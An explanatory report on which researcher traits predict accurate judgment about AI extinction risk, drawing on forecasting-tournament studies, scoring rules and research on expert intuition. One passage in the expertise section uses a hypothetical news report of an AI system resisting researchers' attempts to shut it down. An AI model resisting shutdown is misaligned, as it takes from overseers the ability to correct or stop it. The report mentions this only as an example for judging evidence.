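# Which researcher traits predict good judgment about AI risk

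## How judgment about the future is measured

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm, up to human extinction. People who have studied the subject for years disagree about how large the risk is, so everyone else, including most politicians, journalists and voters, has to decide whose opinion deserves more weight. Psychologists have done research that bears on this decision, mainly using forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Researchers compare those scores with the same people's answers on tests and questionnaires to find which traits go with accurate prediction.

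Forecasts of AI risk differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from spring 2023 in which eleven people worried about AI gave a median chance of 20% that it would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Eleven sceptics gave 0.12%. The organisers had recruited the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap does not represent the field as a whole. But after eight weeks of reading and discussion, the groups were still almost as far apart as before. We cannot yet tell from outcomes which group is closer to the truth.

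The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he had long worried more about climate change than about AI. But he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute largely because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He was already using people's intelligence and how much they had studied the subject as rough cues to their reliability. Whether such cues deserve any trust is at least partly an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to measure judgment.

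### Speculative questions and three senses of good judgment

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a speculative question, meaning one about the future that has no close precedent and whose outcome can't be checked for years or decades.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. To estimate the chance that a particular president will lose office within a year, they can count how often leaders of similar countries have lost office in a year, then adjust for what is special about this one. Because AI lacks a precedent, there is no agreed set of comparable cases. The sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, which drove large mammals extinct on most continents. The historical record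 does not show which comparison is right.

Without an outcome, a forecast can't be scored. This matters more for some senses of "good judgment" than for others, and people use the phrase for at least three things. One is accuracy, the closeness of a person's probabilities to what then happens. Another is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. The third is sound reasoning, which means looking at the relevant evidence, dealing with objections and drawing coherent conclusions. Because luck also affects how a forecast turns out, none of these guarantees the others on any single occasion.

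Before the outcome is known, researchers can check only whether someone's reasoning is sound, and only partly. They can check whether the person's probabilities are coherent, for example whether the chances of all the possible answers add up to 100%. Gowers suggests another test by sorting arguments into layers: a newcomer's first thoughts, the standard replies to them, the replies to those replies, and so on. A person who offers a first-layer argument as if nobody had answered it has not done the reading. These tests can weed out poor contributions, but they leave much disagreement unresolved. In the 2023 project, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the estimates hardly changed.

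### The Brier score

Where outcomes do exist, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. For each possible answer to a question, take 1 if the answer came true and 0 if it did not, subtract the probability that the forecaster gave it, and square the result. The sum of the squares is the score. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, work through the case of a forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then happens:

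(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

The squaring may look arbitrary, but it has a useful consequence. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports some number q. Her expected score is then

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

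The first term depends only on what she believes. The second is zero when her report equals her belief, and it grows as her report moves away from her belief in either direction. So a forecaster minimizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Someone who believes the chance is 75% expects a score of 0.375 if she reports 75%, and 0.455 if she exaggerates to 95%.

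However, a score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgment. If no AI catastrophe comes by 2100, the 20% forecast above will score 0.08 and the 0.12% forecast will score almost zero. The lower forecast would score better even if 20% had been more reasonable given everything anyone could have known. If the catastrophe does come, the scores will be 1.28 and just under 2. Researchers reduce the effect of luck by averaging scores over dozens or hundreds of questions, which is impossible for a one-off event.

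### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

An invented example shows how calibration and discrimination combine. Three people forecast 100 yes-or-no questions, 30 of which turn out "yes". Anna knows only the base rate, so she says 30% every time. Her calibration is perfect, but she doesn't discriminate between likely and unlikely events. Bruno gives 90% to 20 of the questions, and 18 of those events happen. He gives 15% to the other 80, and 12 of those happen. He is as well calibrated as Anna, and he also discriminates. Clara sorts the questions as Bruno does but says 100% where he says 90% and 0% where he says 15%, so she is certain but wrong on 14 questions.

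| Forecaster | Score from the base rate alone | Change from discrimination | Change from poor calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Bruno | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Clara | 0.42 | −0.18 | +0.04 | 0.28 |

Clara is overconfident but still scores clearly better than Anna. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, because a person can achieve it by always predicting the base rate. That strategy helps little when people disagree about the base rate itself.

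### Questions of unequal difficulty

In most tournaments people choose which questions to answer, so someone who picks easy ones will have a flattering average. The usual remedy is to standardise scores within each question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the calculation in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a review of methods for finding skilled forecasters. The average score of comparable forecasters on a question is subtracted from the person's score, and the result is divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those forecasters' scores spread. For example, if lower scores are better and an easy question has an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a score of 0.20 becomes +1, which is poor. On a hard question with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a score of 0.50 becomes −1, which is good even though the raw score is worse than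 the 0.20 on the easy question.

Some researchers also use item-response models, which come from the design of school exams. These models estimate each person's skill together with how well each forecasting question distinguishes more skilled people from less skilled ones. On a math exam, for example, a hard problem can separate an excellent mathematician from a fair one, but both will get a very easy problem right.

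Both methods yield relative scores, which show who did better than their peers on the same questions. Someone would still rank first on questions that nobody could predict. To claim that forecasters have real foresight, one also needs an absolute benchmark, such as the score a person would get by guessing.

### What a correlation means when choosing between two people

Once every forecaster has a standardised score, researchers can compute its correlation with a trait such as intelligence. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Lower Brier scores are better, so Mellers and colleagues, like Atanasov and Himmelstein, report negative correlations for traits that go with accuracy. From here on, this report reverses those signs, so a positive correlation always means that forecasters with more of the trait tended to be more accurate.

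It is hard to have a feeling for whether 0.2 is a lot. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offers a translation that suits the problem of whom to trust. Pick two people at random from the group under study and note which of them scores higher on the trait. The chance that this person is also the better forecaster is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

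with the arcsine in radians. The formula assumes that trait and accuracy are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that the relationship between them is a straight line. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, for which r is 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

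The formula can be explained by drawing the trait and accuracy as two directions on a sheet of paper, with an angle between them whose cosine is r. The directions are at right angles when r = 0 and coincide when r = 1. The difference between two random people is an arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction, and the chance that the two measures rank the pair in opposite orders is the angle divided by 180 degrees. At r = 0.50 the angle is 60 degrees, so the orders differ a third of the time and match two thirds of the time.

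The trait is a better guide when the people being compared differ a great deal, as they often do. The last column of the table gives the chance, on the same assumption, when one person is two standard deviations higher on the trait than the other, which would be 30 points on an IQ scale.

| Correlation with accuracy | Higher scorer is the better forecaster (random pair) | Same, with a gap of two standard deviations |
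|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.23 | 57% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 95% |

The second row is typical. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and various other measures, and the median size was 0.23. Using a trait of that strength to pick the better of two random forecasters improves on a coin toss by seven percentage points. That is useful for selecting a panel of a hundred people, but not much help in deciding which of two people in a disagreement is right.

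These percentages are approximate because they assume that scores follow a bell curve, and real accuracy scores are lopsided. In the data of Mellers and colleagues, the worst forecaster was more than twice as far from the average as the best. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, show that Dunlap's figure is also the chance that a person above average on the trait is above average in accuracy, but their result depends on the same assumption.

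A correlation also doesn't establish what causes what. People who think longer about a question may predict better because of the extra thought, or they may think longer because they are talented at forecasting and enjoy it. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to become a better forecaster, but someone who only wants to know whom to believe can use any trait that reliably accompanies accuracy, provided the link still holds for the kind of question at hand.

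### Tournaments and superforecasters

Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. IARPA launched a large tournament in 2011, after a National Academy of Sciences report stressed the need to track the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. Five university groups competed to make the best predictions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012 and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a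 question closed.

Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years. Their average Brier score was 0.30, which is better than the 0.53 someone would get by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers to every question. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. These were the original superforecasters, and the word now covers anyone whom organisers have selected for top accuracy in a large tournament. IARPA later ran a second contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which provides some of the same kinds of data.

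Atanasov and Himmelstein's method for finding top forecasters is to start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. Speculative questions don't provide that many outcomes to score in so short a time. The research group AI Impacts cautions in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) that the project's questions were mainly about geopolitics and covered a few years ahead at most, so its lessons may not apply to technological change or more distant events.

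### Four traits and a sceptical view

Four traits are candidates for predicting good judgment about AI risk. The first is general intelligence, particularly fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new reasoning problems. Its defenders can argue that a problem without precedent requires the ability to reason about unfamiliar things.

Others would trust domain experts, meaning people with training, research or professional experience in the subject of the question. They think nobody can weigh an argument about AI systems without understanding how those systems work. A CV is enough to establish this kind of expertise, but not forecasting skill, which shows only in scored predictions.

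Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and weigh it fairly. The argument for it is that intelligent, well-informed people can use those strengths to defend a conclusion they reached long ago.

The remaining candidate is a proven forecasting record. Those who favour it would set aside theories about what makes a good forecaster and listen to the people whose past probability estimates were accurate.

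The view opposed to all four is that nobody has shown that any trait helps on questions this speculative. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Some people who give such figures agree. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

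## The case for general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the term general intelligence for whatever the tests have in common. The case for trusting intelligent people about AI risk starts from how new the problem is. A doctor who has treated hundreds of cases of pneumonia can draw on them to judge how the next patient will fare. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a person assessing the risk has to judge which past events resemble it, follow arguments with several steps, and notice when an appealing conclusion doesn't follow.

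Intelligence tests, especially tests of fluid intelligence, measure the ability to reason about new problems. In the tournaments where researchers gave such tests, people with higher scores made better forecasts on average. If judging new questions depends on this ability, a more intelligent person's opinion should count for more on a question as unusual as AI risk, other things being equal.

Mellers and colleagues explain how several abilities might help a forecaster. Inductive reasoning helps people find useful analogies, such as earlier cases of African leaders falling from power. Cognitive control, the ability to override an obvious but wrong answer, leads them to think longer. Numerical skill helps with questions such as whether oil futures will pass $115 a barrel by a given date, because a numerate person will ask how close the price already is and how often it moves that far. AI risk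 offers few such numbers, but judging it can require assessing analogies, such as whether the arrival of humans is a good comparison for the arrival of advanced AI.

The least certain part of this argument is that reasoning becomes more valuable as questions become less familiar. Tournaments do not test this directly, because their questions are about subjects with many precedents, such as elections, prices and wars. The link between intelligence and accuracy on those questions is much better established.

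### The 2011–2013 tournament

The most detailed evidence comes from the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. To enter, people needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, 83% were men, and the average age was 36. Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 people who had each made at least 30 predictions. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, and the average person attempted 121 questions. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to work in teams or to receive training in probability. They left the elite teams out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the results.

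The main intelligence test was a 12-item version of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each item shows a grid of abstract figures with one missing, and the person chooses the figure that completes the pattern. The forecasters also took a short numeracy test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. One item in an extended version of the latter states that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and asks whether it follows that roses are flowers. It does not follow, even though roses are flowers.

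| Test | Correlation with accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Cognitive reflection (three items) | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Cognitive reflection (four further items) | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Combined intelligence score | 0.22 | – |

Reliability here means how consistently a test's items rank the same people, with a maximum of 1. The numeracy test had low reliability because it was too easy. Between 86% and 93% of forecasters answered each item correctly, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

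Intelligence predicted accuracy even when the researchers controlled for open-minded thinking, political knowledge, training and teamwork. A forecaster one standard deviation higher in intelligence was still 0.18 standard deviations more accurate. Some of this advantage came from revising predictions more often, which more intelligent forecasters tended to do. Frequent revision had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, the highest of any measure in the study. But the association between intelligence and accuracy remained strong when the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question. This is encouraging for the argument that intelligence predicts good judgment about AI risk, because people thinking about a speculative question cannot improve their forecasts by following the news until the answer is nearly obvious.

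People who spent longer on the matrix puzzles tended to be better forecasters, with a correlation of 0.12. A high puzzle score may therefore partly reflect a willingness to work hard at a dull task, which weakens the case that raw reasoning power improves forecasting.

The researchers also used the tournament to examine an old dispute about expertise. Some psychologists think that top performers in any field need exceptional ability. Others, such as Anders Ericsson, argue that beyond a moderately high level of intelligence, long, deliberate practice is what matters. If Ericsson is right, the advantage of intelligent forecasters should shrink as everyone gains experience. It did shrink, as the correlation between matrix scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. The researchers found a similar fall when they compared the first and last 30 or 40.

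This fall in the correlation could support using intelligence to judge opinions about AI risk. Forecasters in the tournament saw their scores after each question closed, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody can practise on AI catastrophes in this way, so the correlation for inexperienced forecasters may be more relevant. However, the researchers did not vary the amount of practice experimentally, and they moved some people to different training or team conditions between the two years, so practice may not explain the fall. Even the early correlation is small: picking the more intelligent of two random forecasters would identify the more accurate one only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

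### Volunteers and paid workers

A single tournament could have had unusual participants. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) repeated the analysis with two groups from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the later IARPA contest. The first group was 326 unpaid volunteers who worked on 188 geopolitical questions in 2018. The second was 547 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to forecast on 398 questions in 2019. The researchers calculated accuracy in three ways, which differ in how they allow for a question's difficulty and the time left before its answer is known. The ranges below cover all three.

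| Measure | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number series | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Numeracy | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.20 to 0.22 | not measured |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.10 to 0.15 | not measured |
| Education | 0.13 to 0.17 | −0.08 to −0.03 |

Every intelligence test correlated positively with accuracy in both groups, but the ranking of the tests differed. Matrix puzzles predicted accuracy best in the earlier tournament and worst among the 2018 volunteers, so these data give little reason to prefer one type of test to another.

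Education, by contrast, was the most useful predictor among the volunteers but of no use among the paid workers. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu think this is because the paid workers differed too little in education, as only 11% of them had a bachelor's degree. Whatever the reason, the result is grounds for caution about using qualifications as a substitute for a test score.

To test whether traits could improve a group forecast, the researchers then gave more weight to forecasters whose intelligence, thinking style, knowledge and background predicted high accuracy. The group's Brier score improved from 0.271 to 0.239 among the volunteers, but only from 0.339 to 0.331 among the paid workers. These gains come from all the traits together, not from intelligence alone. The traits were most useful early on, because a forecaster's record predicted accuracy better once about 20 questions had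 closed.

### A one-hour test for forecasters

Intelligence might predict accuracy better than a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 implies, because short puzzle tests are a limited measure of it. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed an hour-long test to identify good forecasters. They report that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Some of its tasks measure specialised abilities, such as using base rates properly and revising a probability in light of new evidence. These abilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for more traditional measures of intelligence.

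The share of variance that a test explains is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, so the 75% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. This figure doesn't reflect intelligence alone, because the test includes real forecasting questions as well as reasoning tasks. Some of its success comes from using people's accuracy on some forecasts to predict their accuracy on others, which is closer to checking their record than to measuring their intelligence.

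*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports how well the reasoning tasks from the same research project predicted accuracy without the forecasting questions. In the first study, 170 people recruited on Facebook took tests that produced 20 scores and made forecasts on 15 questions. Overall test performance correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions, the correlation was 0.67, which corresponds to 45% of the variance. That is well below 75% but far above the 5% that a correlation of 0.23 represents.

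The result does not seem to depend on complicated statistics. In the first study, a simple average of people's test scores correlated with accuracy at 0.70, nearly the same as the score from the full model. When the researchers scored the 1,194 people with a model fitted only to the first group, the correlation was again about 0.67.

They also worked out which tests were worth the time. They used an item-response model, treating each test like an exam question, to calculate how much information each test gives about people at each level of ability. A test gives a lot of information at a certain level if small differences in ability there lead to clear differences in score. If the information quadruples, the margin of error in the estimate of a person's ability halves.

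Three tests gave the most information: matrix puzzles, Bayesian updating and denominator neglect. In Bayesian updating, people revise a probability as evidence comes in. Denominator neglect is the mistake of preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is the larger number. Matrix puzzles took about 11 minutes, but denominator neglect and cognitive reflection took two or three minutes each and gave the most information per minute. The complete set took around 103 minutes, but scores on a 17-minute selection of short tests had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy.

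The adaptive version saves time by using each person's results so far to choose their next test. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. A computer estimates the person's ability from the result, picks the remaining test that would reveal most about someone at that level, and repeats. Merkle and colleagues simulated this with the results of 146 people from the first study and found that the last half-hour of testing added almost nothing. They also found that the computer chose nearly the same order for everyone, so a fixed sequence would do almost as well.

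Most of the tests distinguished better among people of low ability than among people of high ability. Two people who both understand proportions well will avoid the trick in a denominator neglect problem and get nearly full marks, even if one is a much better reasoner. People who understand proportions less well will make different numbers of mistakes, so their scores will spread out. The scoring method also caps results at the highest score from the first study, which hides differences among people who beat it. Harder tests might separate strong reasoners better, but these are most useful for identifying people who are likely to forecast badly.

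The results for superforecasters are consistent with this. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues report that two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile on the proficiency test. If the test had nothing to do with forecasting skill, only a quarter would have done so. But someone who listened only to the top quarter of test-takers would have ignored about a third of these proven forecasters.

### Why the correlations differ so much

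It may seem that 0.23 and 0.67 cannot both be right. They can, because the studies measured different things in different people.

The forecasting tasks differed. In the studies by Merkle and colleagues, every question was about a quantity that changes over time, and participants gave a range of values for it at a future date, with a stated chance that the truth would fall below each value, rather than the probability of an event. Someone who is uncomfortable with numbers will do badly at both this task and the reasoning tests. The tournament questions were about events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria in three months. Forecasters could spend weeks reading, talking to teammates and revising their answers, so differences in effort and working conditions also affected their scores, which left less of the variation for intelligence to explain.

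The tests also differed. Twelve puzzles measure ability less precisely than a long set of varied tasks, and imprecise measurement weakens a correlation. Statisticians can estimate by how much. They divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which were 0.71 for the matrix puzzles and 0.88 for forecasting accuracy:

0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29

So imprecision explains only a little of the gap. The length of the test battery is not the main reason either, since the denominator neglect tasks alone correlated above 0.5 with accuracy.

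The remaining difference is who took part. Participants in the tournament had degrees and had volunteered for two hours of tests and months of forecasting. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the matrix puzzles, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test they averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 average for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People recruited through Facebook are likely to vary more in their scores.

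A correlation is usually weaker when everyone in a study was selected on the trait in question, an effect called range restriction. Height helps a lot in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which of two professional players is better, because nearly all professionals are tall.

The size of the effect can be derived from a simple model. Suppose that the correlation between a trait and accuracy is r in the whole population, and measure both in standard deviations. A person's expected accuracy then rises by r for each extra unit of the trait. The trait accounts for r² of the variance in accuracy, and other causes account for 1 − r². Now take a selected group in which the spread of the trait is only u times as large. If the other causes vary as much as before, the trait contributes r²u² to the variance and the total is 1 − r² + r²u². The correlation within the group is therefore

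ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.67 and half the original spread, this gives

0.335 / √(0.551 + 0.112) = 0.41

With three tenths of the spread in intelligence, the result is 0.26. Intelligence has the same effect on accuracy in all these cases. It is less useful for ranking the members of the selected group only because they differ less in intelligence but just as much in luck, effort and knowledge.

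Range restriction cannot account for the whole difference between the correlations of 0.67 and 0.23. For that, the spread of matrix scores among the tournament forecasters would have to be about 26% of the spread in the wider population. The forecasters' scores had a standard deviation of 2.43, so the wider population would need one of more than 9 points, but the standard deviation cannot exceed 6 on a test scored from 0 to 12. The forecasters' scores also covered that full range. Range restriction probably explains part of the gap, and the different kinds of forecasting task probably explain much of the rest.

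### Comparing AI researchers

Universities and companies have already selected AI researchers for ability, through exams, doctoral programmes and job interviews. We can only guess how much this narrows their spread of ability, but two simple cases show how much it could matter. On a bell curve, people in the top quarter of the population have about half the spread of the whole population, and people in the top 1% have about three tenths. The table gives the correlation in each group and the chance that the more intelligent of two random members is the better forecaster. The percentages are approximate because selected groups do not follow a bell curve.

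| Group | Spread of intelligence | Correlation with accuracy | Higher scorer is the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Top quarter | about 0.5 | 0.41 | 63% |
| Top 1% | about 0.3 | 0.26 | 58% |

Real selection is less strict than a cut-off on an intelligence test, because employers also care about traits such as persistence and programming experience. This would leave a wider spread of intelligence among researchers, and so a higher correlation. But 0.67 is probably too high a starting point, because it comes from forecasts of numerical quantities, and questions about AI catastrophe have at least as much in common with the political questions in the tournaments. If the correlation is 0.23 among people like the tournament forecasters, and AI researchers have half their spread, the correlation among researchers falls to 0.12. The more intelligent of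 two researchers would then be the better forecaster only 54% of the time.

The formula also assumes that extra intelligence is worth the same at every level. If Ericsson is right that it matters little beyond a certain point, these figures overstate how well intelligence predicts judgment among leading researchers. But only exceptionally able people may be able to assess the most difficult arguments about AI, in which case the figures are too low. Tournament data cannot settle this, because the questions did not involve such arguments and the tests were poor at distinguishing between the strongest reasoners.

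Intelligence still matters when people differ in it a lot. Someone who scores two standard deviations higher than another person is the better forecaster 63% of the time if the correlation is 0.23, and 90% of the time if it is 0.67. So it is reasonable to pay attention when many very able people take a risk seriously, as Gowers did, and to discount someone who makes elementary mistakes with probabilities. But both the worried and the sceptical include very able people. Their ability is a reason to examine both sets of arguments, though it hardly helps in choosing between them. Some psychologists also suspect that clever people are just better at defending what they already believe.

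The public does not know researchers' test scores, so people judge intelligence from prizes, famous discoveries or an impressive interview. If such a reputation has a correlation of 0.5 with measured intelligence, and predicts forecasting accuracy only for that reason, its correlation with accuracy will be half that of the test score. For researchers from the top quarter of the population, even the generous figure of 0.41 would drop to about 0.2, and the researcher with the more brilliant reputation would be the better forecaster about 57% of the time.

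## The case for subject expertise

A very intelligent person can be badly wrong about a subject she has never studied. Mellers and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 question about whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September. A newcomer who read that most members favoured recognition might have expected it within days, but someone who understood the UN would have known that the permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote.

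People who trust domain experts on AI risk think many facts about the subject are hard to interpret without specialist knowledge. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system resisted researchers' attempts to shut it down. How worrying this is depends on what the researchers had told the system to do, how often it resisted and whether other systems behave the same way. A specialist knows to ask these questions and may already know the answers. She also understands how companies build and train AI systems, so she can tell which disaster scenarios are technically plausible and which unsolved problems matter most.

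Outsiders also struggle to judge arguments, partly because they don't know which ones specialists have already answered. An obvious alternative is to defer to people who have done the reading.

Expertise can sometimes answer even a question without precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. There was no base rate, and a good record of predicting elections would not have helped. But the physicists had a well-tested theory of the mechanism, so they could calculate that the hot air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. AI researchers know a lot about existing systems, but they have no comparably reliable theory of what far more capable ones would do.

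### When experience produces good judgment

Psychologists once disagreed about whether experts were highly skilled or little better than novices. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to which experts each side had studied. Decision researchers had mostly looked at professions that judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had tended to study experts in fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same. Shanteau argued that competence depends partly on the expert's knowledge and abilities and partly on the task.

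James Shanteau found that astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

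Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. In one study, nurses could recognise babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified real warning signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Stock traders may have just as much experience, but they lack reliable cues. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

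Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. His confidence must have grown with every case. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is generally a poor sign of accuracy, because it often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is.

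### Applying the conditions to AI risk

AI research has some regularities. For example, systems trained with more computing power have tended to perform better. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on choices by companies and governments, and on how systems more capable than today's would behave. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political events as almost completely unpredictable. They note that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how. Forecasts of AI catastrophe share at least some of this difficulty.

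The feedback condition is more clearly unmet. An AI researcher soon learns whether a new training method works, but she learns almost nothing about whether her estimate of extinction risk is right. The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to show whether the worried or the sceptical are right, since few people in either group expected one by now. Someone who predicts every year that no catastrophe will happen in the next twelve months will be right until one does.

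Shanteau's list of task features that help experts leads to a similar conclusion. The table applies seven of these features to AI catastrophe and, for comparison, to a much narrower question.

| Experts tend to do better when | Will AI cause a catastrophe this century? | How will the next AI model score on an existing test? |
|---|---|---|
| the problem is fairly predictable | no | often |
| similar cases come up repeatedly | no | yes |
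| feedback is available | no | yes, within months |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | no | mostly |
| objective analysis is possible | partly | yes |
| they can break the problem into parts | partly | yes |
| they have decision aids, such as formulas | no | yes, such as trend lines |

The same researcher could therefore judge the question in the last column well and the one beside it poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Success at the first task can make the analyst, and everyone watching, too confident about the second. An AI researcher whose technical predictions keep coming true runs the same risk when she estimates the probability of extinction.

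However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, meaning judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Their conditions do not rule out a careful argument from known mechanisms, such as the one about the atmosphere. Outsiders therefore have a reason to treat an expert's explanations differently from her unexplained estimates. A researcher who explains how a particular safeguard could fail is using knowledge that she has had the chance to test, but if she gives a 15% chance of catastrophe without an explanation, she may be relying on an intuition that nothing has ever corrected.

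World politics also lacks most of the features on Shanteau's list. Mellers and colleagues note that it changes constantly, gives slow feedback and offers forecasters few tested aids. They cite an experiment in which the wording of a choice between risks swayed intelligence analysts more than it swayed college students, perhaps because the analysts had picked up bad habits at work. Yet the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project easily beat chance, and those who did well early on tended to keep doing well. Mellers and colleagues partly credit regular feedback, which organisers could also provide on short-term questions about AI.

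Even where expert judgment is weak, there may be nothing better. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared the judgments of professionals with those of simple formulas. The formulas did clearly better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. But building such a formula requires many similar cases with known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophe.

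### Knowledge tests in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project tested forecasters' knowledge as well as their reasoning. In the first year, forecasters answered 35 true-or-false questions about current affairs, such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute, and in the second year they took a 50-item test. Scores on these tests correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.18 and 0.20. When Mellers and colleagues combined the two tests into a single measure of knowledge, the correlation was 0.22, the same as for their combined measure of intelligence.

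The knowledge tests were less reliable than the matrix puzzles, so they may understate the value of knowledge. The correction for imprecise measurement used earlier for the puzzles gives, for the second-year test,

0.20 / √(0.64 × 0.88) = 0.27

The first-year test gave almost the same result, and the corrected figure for the puzzles was 0.29. So knowledge was about as useful as reasoning ability in this tournament.

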